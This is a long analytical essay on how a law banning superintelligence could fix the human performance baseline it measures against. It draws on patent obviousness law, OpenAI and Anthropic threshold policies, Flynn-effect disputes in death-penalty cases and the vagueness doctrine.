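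Examiners can stop people from using AI during a test by supervising them, but they can't undo any effect that ten years of working with AI has had on people's skills. Suppose a task took 10 hours without AI in 2022 and takes 8 with it. If people later fall out of practice and need 12 hours without AI, the measured saving rises from 20% to 33%, even though the AI has not improved. The same decline in skill would make a system under test appear further ahead of unaided humans, even if the system had not changed.

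Shin and colleagues could measure how well people played Go in 1950 because players wrote down their moves. Most work leaves no such record. Suppose that by 2036 the median adult in the earlier example completes 75 of the 100 tasks with AI but only 15 without it, down from 20 today. A court could test people under both conditions that year, but unless examiners had recorded today's score of 20, it could not tell that unaided performance had fallen.

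## How does patent law handle a human standard that rises with its tools?

Patent law has decades of experience with a human standard that rises as tools improve. A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious. Judges, often ruling years later, ask whether it would have been obvious to a *skilled person*, an imagined practitioner of ordinary skill in the field, given the technology that existed at the time. As real practitioners get better tools, more inventions become obvious to the skilled person and fewer qualify for patents.

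### An ordinary engineer who has read everything

Since 1952, the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter* has barred a patent on any invention that, as a whole, would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to establish what the earlier technology was, how the invention differs from it, and how much skill practitioners ordinarily have. Judges may also consider what happened in the market, such as whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem.

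The leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), was about an accelerator pedal. An inventor named Engelgau had patented an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed part of it. An earlier patent by Asano described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and manufacturers already sold sensors that fitted various pedals. The trial judge defined a skilled pedal designer as someone with a mechanical engineering degree, or equivalent experience, who was familiar with pedal control systems. The judge found Engelgau's patent invalid because such a designer could have put a sensor on Asano's pedal. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge.

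Judges assume that the skilled person knows all the relevant earlier technology, which no real engineer does. Engelgau's application didn't mention Asano's pedal, and the patent office approved his claim without considering it. Judges still assumed that the skilled person knew about the pedal.

In other respects the skilled person is unexceptional. The Supreme Court described someone with ordinary creativity who is "not an automaton". The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) tells American patent examiners not to ask what would have been obvious to the inventor or to "geniuses in the art at hand". A brilliant inventor can therefore patent an idea that seemed obvious to them, provided it wouldn't have been obvious to an ordinary colleague. Among the baselines a superintelligence ban could use, the skilled person is much closer to the median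 practising specialist than to the top expert.

Examiners have no formula for the level of skill. The manual lists five factors they may consider: the problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the pace of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of people who work in the field. They may weigh the factors differently from case to case. One examiner defined the skilled person as someone with doctorate-level training who worked at least 40 hours a week in semiconductor research. The office's appeal board rejected the definition and said that credentials can't define the skilled person. The judge in the pedal case, however, relied partly on a degree. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art*, complained that the main patent appeals court had given "remarkably little guidance" on how to use such factors.

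The European Patent Office (EPO) applies a similar test. The EPO's *Inventive step* quotes the governing treaty, which requires that an invention be "not obvious to a person skilled in the art". The skilled person may be a team if the work calls for one, such as a physicist and a surgeon for a laser that cuts tissue. A team knows more than either member alone, so more inventions are obvious to it. The EPO also assumes that the skilled person has the equipment for routine experiments in the field.

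### Skill on the filing date

Judges assess the skilled person's abilities as they stood just before the "effective filing date", usually the day the inventor first applied for the patent. Before Congress amended the statute in 2011, judges used the date of the invention instead.

Patent law fixes the human standard for each patent at the time of the application, so later applications face a higher standard as tools improve. Suppose a chemist applied for a patent on a battery in 2010 and a competitor challenges it in 2025. The court asks what an ordinary battery chemist could have done in 2010 and ignores any software that came out later. A chemist who applies for a patent on a different battery in 2025 has to meet the 2025 standard.

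The rule is attractive to anyone drafting a ban because nobody has to amend the patent statute when laboratories buy better equipment, whereas officials had to keep revising the export threshold for computers. The rule also specifies which tools people may use, since the skilled person has whatever was routine in the field on the filing date.

### Two attempts to patent a gene

Two American cases, decided 14 years apart, show how the standard rises. In each, scientists had isolated the DNA with the instructions for making a particular protein. Other scientists had already described the protein, and a standard laboratory manual explained how to isolate genes in general.

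A protein is a chain of amino acids, and knowing that chain does not reveal the DNA behind it, because a cell can encode most amino acids in several ways. *A NAIL in the Coffin for Gene Patents* (Kwan, 2010) gives the example of a chain of seven units of leucine, an amino acid with six possible codes. That chain has 6^7, or 279,936, possible DNA sequences. For a real protein of 79 amino acids, the number exceeds 10^36. Scientists have to isolate the gene to find out which sequence an organism uses.

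The patent office lost the earlier case, *In Re Thomas F. Deuel* (1995), at the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents. Deuel and three colleagues had isolated the DNA for a protein that makes cells divide. The office's examiner argued that an ordinary scientist could have done the same using the manual and an earlier publication that gave the first 19 amino acids of a similar protein. The court held that the existence of a general method was "essentially irrelevant". It reasoned that the molecules were not obvious because nobody could have pictured them exactly before isolating them. The judges also repeated an older rule that an invention is not obvious merely because it was "obvious to try".

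The Federal Circuit sided with the patent office in *In re Marek Z. Kubin and Raymond G. Goodwin* (2009). Kubin and Goodwin had isolated the DNA for NAIL, a protein on the surface of certain immune cells. An earlier patent had described the same protein under another name, along with an antibody that binds to it and a five-step procedure for isolating its gene. The judges found that an ordinary scientist would have had good reason to look for the gene and a reasonable expectation of finding it. They therefore held that the DNA was obvious, even though nobody had published its sequence.

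Both the science and the law had changed between the two decisions. The office's appeal board found that gene isolation had "advanced significantly" between the filing dates of the two applications. In the pedal case in 2007, the Supreme Court also rejected the old rule about inventions that are obvious to try. When a problem needs solving and the field offers a limited number of predictable solutions, an ordinary practitioner has good reason to try them, and the one that works may well be obvious. The table shows the two changes separately.

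| | Earlier research available to Deuel's team | Earlier research available to Kubin and Goodwin |
|---|---|---|
| Law in 1995 | not obvious (actual decision) | probably not obvious |
| Law after *KSR* | uncertain | obvious (actual decision) |

Kwan argues that Kubin and Goodwin would have won under the 1995 law, because it made general methods irrelevant however routine they had become. Kevin Noonan (2007), a patent lawyer, thought the facts alone justified a different result. For instance, Kubin and Goodwin could buy an antibody specific to their protein and knew the DNA sequence of the mouse version, while Deuel's team had neither advantage. Kwan is probably right about the old law, since the 1995 judges wanted earlier research that pointed to the exact molecule, and the patent with the five-step procedure didn't contain the sequence.

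It is harder to judge whether Deuel's team would have lost under the new law. The earlier publication suggested that the protein occurred only in the brain, but the team found the genes by searching material from a human placenta and a cow's uterus. An ordinary scientist might have looked in the wrong tissue or found the same gene in the brain. Success was also less predictable without an antibody. The change in the law was therefore probably necessary for the result in *Kubin*, and the scientific progress may have been necessary too.

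Noonan also objected that the office had confused the method with the product. A method of finding a gene can be obvious even when the sequence it reveals is surprising. The same problem would arise under a ban. Suppose an ordinary engineer could easily run a search program for a month, but nobody could predict the design it would find. A court would have to decide whether the engineer counts as able to produce that design.

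Judges can change how they interpret a statute even if it specifies a date. Kubin and Goodwin applied for their patent before the pedal decision, but the judges assessed the skill of that earlier time under the newer law. A criminal defendant would have more protection. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned trespass convictions because a state court had unexpectedly broadened the offence after the defendants acted. But judges could still narrow a ban by deciding that "human performance" means the performance of people with the latest tools, even if nobody's abilities had changed.

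### What if the skilled person has AI?

AI could make many more inventions obvious under the existing test. An ordinary practitioner has good reason to try a limited number of predictable solutions, and better tools make a larger number manageable. A chemist who can test 20 compounds a month would need more than 40 years to test 10,000 candidates. If an AI system reliably picks the best 20, the chemist can test them in a month. A court might reasonably decide that the successful compound was obvious to a chemist with the system but not to one without it.

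In *Everything Is Obvious*, law professor Ryan Abbott proposed changing the skilled person to reflect this. He argued that once researchers in a field commonly use "inventive machines", AI systems that can invent, the skilled person should be someone using such a machine. When machines replace human inventors in the field, the skilled person should become a machine too. This matches the progression from an unaided baseline to an AI-assisted one and then to AI itself.

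An inventive machine can innovate and consider all earlier technology, whereas the skilled person has only ordinary creativity. Under the proposal, more and more inventions will therefore count as obvious as the machines improve. In the abstract reprinted by IP-Watch, Abbott writes that "the end of obviousness means the end of patents", at least in their present form. Abbott does not regard this as a disaster, because society no longer needs to reward inventing with patents if commonly used computers can easily reproduce every invention.

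Abbott would also require applicants to disclose when a machine had contributed to conceiving an invention. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2018), he expected the new standard to make decisions more predictable, because examiners would ask whether a machine could reproduce the invention. He also expected better decisions, because the standard would reflect what machines can do. The blog's reviewer doubted that either benefit was clear.

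There are good reasons to doubt the predictability. Asking whether a machine could reproduce an invention sounds like an experiment, but the result depends on how many times examiners run it. If a machine has a probability *p* of producing the invention on each independent run, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A machine with a 1% chance of success on each run has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs and a more than 99% chance in 500. The law would need to specify the number of runs and whether the machine must recognise which of its answers is right, since an examiner who has read the application already knows. The wording of the request could also reveal part of the solution.

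epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach* reports that two EPO appeal decisions, T 1193/23 and T 206/22, rejected attempts to use a chatbot's answers as evidence of the skilled person's understanding. The answers depend on the context of the question, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained, and the model may have learned of discoveries made after the relevant date. The article suggests that archived models could solve the last problem. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, could for example represent the AI of its time in a case about a later application. An archived model would still not show what an ordinary person would do with its answers.

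Other legal scholars are wary of claims that new technology upsets the whole law. In an article on AI and patents, Burk (2021) quotes Lyria Bennett Moses's view that legal problems caused by technological change are "relatively rare and quite specific". The existing test gives this view some support because it already lets judges take account of better tools, as they did when isolating genes became routine. They may not need a new imaginary person for every new tool.

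### What the patent offices have said

On 30 April 2024, the US patent office asked the public how AI affects patentability, in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (USPTO, 2024). WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Prior Art* (2024) counted fifteen questions, covering AI's effect on earlier technology, on the skilled person's knowledge and on decisions about patentability. The office also asked when a solution is obvious to try and how predictable a field is, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes Request for Comments* (2024). AI is most likely to change these two parts of the obviousness test.

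The patent office has not adopted Abbott's proposal in its examiners' manual. The manual's section on ordinary skill, on a page last modified in March 2026, doesn't mention AI, but examiners could still consider it under two of the five factors, the sophistication of the technology and the pace of innovation. The office's November 2025 guidance on inventions made with AI dealt with who counts as the inventor, not with what the skilled person can do.

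The EPO has kept its test as well. In a 2026 decision on an application involving DABUS, an AI system that its creator wanted recognised as an inventor, an EPO appeal board said that inventions developed with AI can still qualify for patents. The passage quoted by Just Patent Law (2026) repeats the usual test, which is whether the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the art. The test does not depend on what would have been obvious to the machine that helped the inventor.

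European patent lawyers emphasise the difference between what a skilled person *could* have done and what they *would* have done. Carpmaels' *AI and inventive step* (2026) explains that the European Patent Office (EPO) asks what they would have done. Suppose an AI system can produce a new drug formula if someone asks it to modify a particular obscure molecule. An ordinary chemist with the system could have found the formula, but the formula is obvious only if the chemist would have had a reason to start from that molecule.

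The EPO may not hold this position for long. In January 2026, an EPO judge said that AI was forcing a reassessment of who counts as a skilled person and that the threshold for obviousness might have to change (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). The EPO's examination guidelines gained a section on AI in 2026, but according to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, it covers the responsibilities of people who appear before the office and the office's own use of AI. The section doesn't give the skilled person an AI assistant.

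### A rising standard helps AI developers

A rising human standard has opposite effects in patent law and under a superintelligence ban. An inventor has to exceed the standard to get a patent, so a higher standard means fewer patents. Under a ban, a developer has to stay below the standard, plus any margin, so a higher standard lets developers legally build more powerful systems.

Suppose a ban covers any system that completes at least 15 more of 100 tasks than people using the tools that are routine in their field. People currently complete 20. A developer releases a system that completes 30, then a new one each year that completes ten more than the last. By the time each new system arrives, people routinely use the previous one and complete as many tasks as it does. Each system is therefore only ten tasks ahead, so the ban never applies, even to the system that completes all 100, seven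 years after the first. This happens even though the people in the comparison don't use the system under test, which is too new to be routine in any field. If the human baseline were fixed at 20, the ban would cover the second system, which completes 40.

Patent law's reason for raising the standard does not carry over well to a ban either. The Fed Circuit Blog's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* quotes the Supreme Court as explaining that "the results of ordinary innovation are not the subject of exclusive rights". If any competent chemist with an AI system can develop a new paint, the public doesn't need to offer anyone a monopoly to get it. The equivalent argument for a ban would be that a system stops being dangerous once ordinary people with ordinary tools can do the same things.

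A human standard that rises with people's tools makes sense only for dangers that those tools reduce. A system that finds flaws in software may be less threatening once every company has used similar tools to fix its own software. But a system that can design a deadly virus is no safer when thousands of people with AI can design one too.

### Mistakes that courts can undo

Patent law can tolerate a vague human standard because people can correct most of its mistakes. The patent office granted Engelgau's patent in May 2001. Teleflex, which held the rights to it, sued its competitor KSR for using a similar pedal, and KSR defended itself by challenging the patent. The patent should never have been granted, and KSR had to pay legal fees and live with uncertainty until it won in the Supreme Court in April 2007, almost six years after the grant. Inventors can also appeal when the office wrongly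 refuses them a patent, as Deuel and his colleagues did.

The American patent office grants roughly 300,000 patents a year, so a single error matters little to the system as a whole. A ban on superintelligence would produce very few cases, and one wrong decision could defeat its purpose, since no appeal could undo a resulting loss of control over AI.

The consequences of misjudging the standard also differ. An inventor who misjudges the skilled person usually loses the patent and the money spent on it, whereas a developer who misjudged the human baseline in the Sanders–Casar proposal could spend up to 20 years in prison. The lack of guidance that Meara criticised inconveniences patent applicants, but a similar lack could make a criminal law unfair or even unconstitutional.

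### Nobody tests the skilled person

A ban that compares performance also needs a measurement of the human standard, which patent law has never produced. The judge in the pedal case settled the level of skill from expert testimony and facts the two companies agreed on. Nobody tested what a group of engineers would do with Asano's pedal and a sensor. According to the examiners' manual, a judge need not specify the level of skill if the earlier technology makes it clear enough.

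Testing real engineers would make little sense, because none of them knows all the relevant earlier technology. Judges can manage without such a test because they can compare the new patent with earlier ones and decide, with the help of experts, whether the step between them was small enough for an ordinary practitioner. A court applying a ban on superintelligence would have no such documents to compare. It would need to know how many contracts, diagnoses or computer programs people get right, and expert witnesses are a poor substitute for test scores when the system and the specialists perform about equally well.

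Patent judges do use some evidence of what real people achieved. If several inventors reach the same solution independently at about the same time, American courts treat this as strong evidence that the solution was within ordinary skill. If others tried to solve the problem and failed, that suggests the solution was beyond ordinary skill. A court could use similar evidence in a case about superintelligence. If dozens of research groups had failed for years to solve a problem that a system solved in an afternoon, the system would clearly have exceeded human performance on that problem, but the court couldn't determine from those failures by how much.

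## Should the baseline be fixed at a date or move?

A moving baseline, unlike one fixed at a date, can rise with every AI tool that people adopt. How much this weakens a ban depends on how far using AI narrows the gap between people and an AI system.

### How far AI use raises the threshold

A small model shows the size of the effect. Let *H* be the number of tasks, out of 100, that people complete without AI when the law passes, and let *A* be the number that the system under test completes. Once people use AI, they gain a share *s* of the system's lead, so they complete *H* + *s*(*A* − *H*) tasks. The system's remaining lead is

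*A* − [*H* + *s*(*A* − *H*)] = (1 − *s*)(*A* − *H*)

If the ban applies when a system leads by a margin *m*, it applies once

*A* − *H* ≥ *m* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose the median adult completes 20 tasks and the ban applies to systems that complete at least 30 more than the baseline. If the baseline is fixed at 20, the ban covers any system that completes 50 or more. If the baseline moves and aided adults gain half of the system's lead, the system has to be 60 tasks ahead of unaided adults, rather than 30, before the ban applies.

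| Share of the lead that people gain (*s*) | Lead needed over unaided adults | Tasks the system must complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.625 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 170, which is impossible |
| 1 | no lead is enough | the ban never applies |

On a test with a maximum score, the ban stops working while *s* is still well below one. In this example, no system can lead the median adult by more than 80 tasks, so once people gain more than 62.5% of the lead, even a system with a perfect score is legal.

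Shares of this size are realistic. In the trial where doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases, GPT-5 scored 39.9 points higher than the unaided doctors, and its suggestions raised their score by 20.3 points, so *s* was about one half.

The model assumes that a single number can describe ability and that people gain the same share however far ahead the system is. It also assumes that they immediately have help from a system as good as the one under test. A law can forbid them to use that system, but a rival's product may be nearly as good. If people have only older tools, *s* is smaller and the ban applies sooner. If people working with AI outperform the AI alone, *s* is greater than one and the system has no lead. The model also holds *H* constant, although people's unaided skills may change as they use AI.

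The length of the delay depends on how fast AI improves. If systems gain ten tasks a year, raising *s* from zero to one half postpones the ban by three years, from the system that completes 50 tasks to the one that completes 80. If their lead over unaided people doubles every year, the delay is only one year. The shorter delay is less reassuring than it sounds, because in both cases the system that triggers the ban is twice as far ahead of unaided people as it would be if *s* were zero.

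### Company policies with dates in them

Two AI companies have come closest to using a fixed-date human baseline for AI, by putting dates into their safety policies. These policies set out the precautions each company will take once a model can do certain dangerous things. They are not laws, and each company judges whether its own models have reached a threshold.

OpenAI updated its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes two thresholds with dated baselines from the new version. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people meaningful help compared with a "baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, it reaches that level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers'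 2024 baseline".

The weapons threshold shows why a company might want a fixed date. Suppose an amateur with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus, and each new model adds three percentage points. If the company compares each model only with the one before, it sees an increase of only three points each time, but comparing the fourth model with the tools of 2021 would show an increase of 12 points.

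Choosing 2021 also avoids having to define AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the tools of 2021 include search engines and scientific journals but hardly any chatbots. A legislature could also set a date before ChatGPT's release, and would then not have to decide whether a search engine counts as AI. Testers would still have to reconstruct the tools of that time, because search engines have changed since 2021. The 2024 baseline is less clear, since many programmers were already using AI by then and the quoted wording leaves open whether that help counts.

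Both dates may soon disappear. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the framework two weeks later, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. That announcement linked to the April 2025 update, so the dated thresholds were probably still in force.

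Anthropic has dropped one date and added another. Its threshold for AI research used to be whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", as quoted in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In an earlier version, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

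In April 2026 Anthropic removed the dates from its threshold. The new threshold was double the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, because readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. But the change also replaced a past period with an estimate of what would be happening now without AI.

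The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was a 9-fold improvement a year, but other sources of progress then slow, so that the yearly improvement would be 4-fold without AI and is 16-fold with it. Under the April wording, this would count as double the expected rate, because 16-fold is two years of 4-fold improvement in one (4 × 4). It would not meet the July threshold, because doubling the historical rate requires an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic explained that it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

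The July version does include a date in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic's baseline therefore includes early chatbots, which OpenAI's excludes.

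OpenAI's leaders have suggested a moving limit for superintelligence. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, every better AI tool would be a reason to permit a more powerful AI, which would be sensible only if the tools also helped people keep control of it.

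### Old test norms in death-penalty cases

American courts have already had to decide what to do when a human baseline gets old. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but left states to work out how to apply the rule. Alabama, for example, requires an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulties in everyday life that began before age 18.

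An IQ score compares a person with other people. The publisher gives the test to a sample of the population and sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The sample's results are the test's norms. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and while the norms are new, about 2.3% of people score below it.

IQ test norms go out of date because people's scores on the same test tend to rise over time, by roughly three points a decade in the United States. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect. If a publisher sets a test's norms in 1980, the average person scores about 106 on it by 2000. If the spread of scores has not changed, someone two standard deviations below average in 2000 scores about 76, which is too high to count as disabled under a cutoff of 70, and only about 0.8% of people score below 70. The date of a test's norms can therefore affect whether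 a prisoner is exempt from execution because of intellectual disability.

Defence lawyers have asked judges to correct IQ scores for the Flynn effect by subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher set the norms. Courts disagree about whether to do so. In *Bowling v. Commonwealth* (2005), Kentucky's highest court refused because the state's statute gave a cutoff of 70 and mentioned no correction. But in *Thomas v. Allen* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Alabama upheld a judge who had taken the effect into account. In *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), Texas's highest criminal court let judges consider the effect when deciding how far to trust a score, but not subtract points for it.

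The US Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement. It ruled in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) that courts must allow for a test's measurement error, but that is a separate problem, because such error can raise or lower one person's score, whereas old norms raise everyone's.

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Court had another opportunity to clarify the use of IQ scores. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder, had taken five tests over almost 40 years, with scores ranging from 72, in 1998, to 78, in 2014, according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court narrowly spares intellectually disabled murderer execution*. A federal judge called it a close case but found him intellectually disabled after considering the tests' margins of error and evidence about his daily life. The Flynn effect could matter in a case this close. If the 1998 test's norms had been just seven years old,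 the usual correction would have lowered Smith's 72 to 69.9.

The case before the Supreme Court concerned how to weigh several scores together, not how to treat old norms. The justices dismissed it by five votes to four on 21 May 2026 without deciding the issue, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place, as PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reported.

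A fixed-date baseline for AI would age similarly. If people's abilities improve after 2027, a comparison with the people of 2027 will overstate a system's lead over the people of 2036. In a death-penalty case, such an overstatement is an error because intellectual disability means functioning far below other people of one's own time. Under a ban, it is an error only if people's new abilities make the system less dangerous.

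The Flynn effect also shows the risk of updating a baseline by formula. In Norway, the scores of military conscripts stopped rising and then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. A fixed correction of 0.3 points a year would have moved their norms in the wrong direction. Test publishers instead measure a new sample from time to time, and the most widely used adult test got new norms in 1997, 2008 and 2024.

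### When a statute gives no date

None of the proposed bans sets a date for its human baseline, so a court would have to choose one. Judges in the United States and Britain start from different principles.

American courts usually give a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that "contracts of employment" in a 1925 law included agreements with independent contractors, because people used the phrase that broadly at the time. A prosecutor could argue that "human performance" in a 2027 law likewise means the performance of people in 2027.

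An American court could follow a statute's original meaning and still let the baseline move, because the meaning of a phrase is distinct from the facts it describes. If a law of 1950 gave a benefit to anyone who earned less than "the average wage", nobody today would use the average wage of 1950. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), a case about whether company shares were "money" under a tax law of 1937. The majority said that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, but that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world".

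The original meaning of "human performance" might do more to exclude AI-assisted work from the baseline. If readers in 2027 understood the term as what people do without AI, a court should keep that limit in 2036, even if almost everyone works with AI by then. The developer would reply that people already used chatbots at work in 2027 and that readers would have counted that work as human performance too.

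British courts presume that an Act is "always speaking", which means they apply it to the world as it is now. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness, though Victorian legislators are unlikely to have understood the term that way. The principle has limits. In *News Corp v HMRC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend an old tax exemption for newspapers to digital editions, partly because it considered print and digital editions different kinds of thing.

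A British judge would therefore be more likely to count new tools as part of human performance, though a prosecutor could reply that a person with a powerful AI is as different from a person without one as a website is from a printed newspaper. A moving baseline makes sense for Alex Sobel's bill, which depends on whether a system could overcome the police and other authorities, because the police of 2036, rather than those of 2026, would have to stop a system built in 2036.

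In both countries, a developer on trial could ask the court to resolve serious doubt about the date in the defendant's favour. That would probably mean a moving baseline in which humans can use AI, because humans would score highest under it.

Even a moving baseline needs a date for each case, just as patent law uses the filing date. Suppose a developer trains a system in 2030 that is 35 tasks ahead of people using that year's AI tools, and the law sets the margin for superintelligence at 30. By the trial in 2033, better tools have cut the lead to 20. The developer is guilty if the court uses the date of training and innocent if it uses the date of the trial. The date of training is fairer, because a developer can't know what tools people will have three years later. Using it also stops defendants from gaining by delaying the trial.

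### Three ways to draft the date

A drafter can fix the baseline at a date, fix it at a date and schedule reviews, or let it move but measure people without AI. The table applies each rule to the earlier example, with a margin of 30 tasks. It assumes that by 2036 the median adult has lost some skill and completes 15 tasks without AI, down from 20 in 2027. The last row shows the result if the baseline moves and people can use AI.

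| Rule in the law | Human score used in 2036 | Tasks at which the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| Named date, 2027 | 20 | 50 |
| Named date with scheduled review | 20, unless a review has changed it | 50, unless a review has changed it |
| Moving, without AI | 15 | 45 |
| Moving, with AI (*s* = 0.5) | 45 | 75 |

The law could fix the baseline at a named date by defining human performance as "the performance of adults working without AI on 1 January 2027". This would give developers a stable threshold that later improvements in AI tools could not raise. However, examiners in 2036 could not go back and test the adults of 2027. They would need new tasks, because developers may have trained their systems on the old ones, and they could not find out how the adults of 2027 would have done on the new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which refers to the professionals of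 2025, has the same weakness.

Officials could reduce the problem by testing people on a large stock of secret tasks before the baseline date and releasing a few for each case. But the stock would eventually run out, and it could never cover kinds of work that emerged later. For example, a stock from 1985 would contain no tasks about defending a website.

The law could set the baseline at a named date and require an expert body to reconsider it every three years, with the old baseline remaining in force until the legislature approves a change. The reviews would let the law take account of dangers that people have learned to manage, such as AI that exploits software flaws which companies have since fixed.

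However, the pressure to raise a threshold is greatest when systems are about to cross it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models reached the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it added a condition that makes the threshold harder to reach. Neither case proves that a company weakened its rules to suit itself. Axios reported that OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and security at the same time, and Anthropic had a reasonable argument for its change. But a legislature would face much heavier lobbying from companies that had already spent billions on the systems. The legislature could protect the review by allowing a higher baseline only if the experts find that people's new abilities make the systems less dangerous, not merely that people can do more.

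**A moving standard that excludes AI.** The law could compare each system with people who work without AI at the time the developer trains it. In the model, this sets *s* to zero, so AI tools no longer raise the threshold directly. Examiners can also test living people on new tasks, which they can't do when the baseline is fixed at a named date.

But excluding AI from the test doesn't remove its influence on the people who take it. In the table, people's loss of skill lowers the threshold from 50 tasks to 45. A system that completes 47 would be legal to build in 2027 and illegal in 2036, although it would be no more dangerous. In fields where people learn from AI, as Go players seem to have done, the threshold would rise instead.

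Excluding AI help from the human baseline becomes harder as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast progress would be without significant help from AI, and once most researchers rely on AI, nobody can observe that rate. A court would have a similar problem in any profession that no longer works without AI. It could recruit specialists and take away their AI tools, but it would be measuring how well they cope with an unfamiliar way of working.

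## Can a human baseline be measured well enough for a court?

A statute can name the people in the comparison, their tools and the date, but someone still has to measure how well those people perform, accurately enough to justify sending a developer to prison. Few of the baselines that AI researchers publish would be accurate enough. The best precedent is the law on self-driving cars, where regulators have turned a human standard into a calculation.

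### What a criminal statute has to make clear

American courts strike down a criminal statute as vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court voided an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Employers paid a range of wages, so there was no single current rate, and the law didn't define how far a locality extended. A ban on AI that exceeds "human performance" has similar gaps, because people's performance also varies and the ban doesn't specify which people count.

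*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is an even closer parallel. A federal law lengthened the sentences of some repeat offenders, and one clause counted any earlier crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Under earlier Supreme Court rulings, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of that crime, and decide whether it was risky enough. The Court found the clause void because judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case or to decide whether it was risky enough. It quoted another judge's list of possible methods for identifying the ordinary case: "A survey? Expert evidence? Google? Gut instinct?" The Court had already tried four times to settle what the clause meant.

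Under the definition in the Sanders–Casar summary, a judge would have to imagine an ordinary human, estimate how well that human performs, and decide how many tasks make up "a broad range". But researchers can measure human performance, unlike the ordinary case of a crime. If the statute described how to measure it, the statute would be much less vulnerable to the objection that succeeded in *Johnson*.

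### Why "reasonable" survives

Courts enforce many standards without numbers. In *Johnson*, the Court accepted that a law may apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. It quoted *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which it had upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, although business people had to judge for themselves what was unreasonable.

British law defines a serious crime by a human baseline and an unquantified margin. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive dangerously if their driving "falls far below" what a competent and careful driver would do, and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Someone who causes a death this way can go to prison for life.

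Jurors can apply that test because most of them have spent years in cars, and they hear what the defendant did. Decades of earlier cases also help lawyers predict the result. Nobody has comparable experience of how the median adult performs across all cognitive work, and the first prosecution under a superintelligence ban would have no earlier cases to draw on.

A vague statute is also more likely to survive a court challenge if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the relevant facts. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* instead recommends strict liability for AI, under which a developer's intentions don't matter. It combines this with precise thresholds, which makes sense because strict liability removes one of the protections that make a vague law tolerable.

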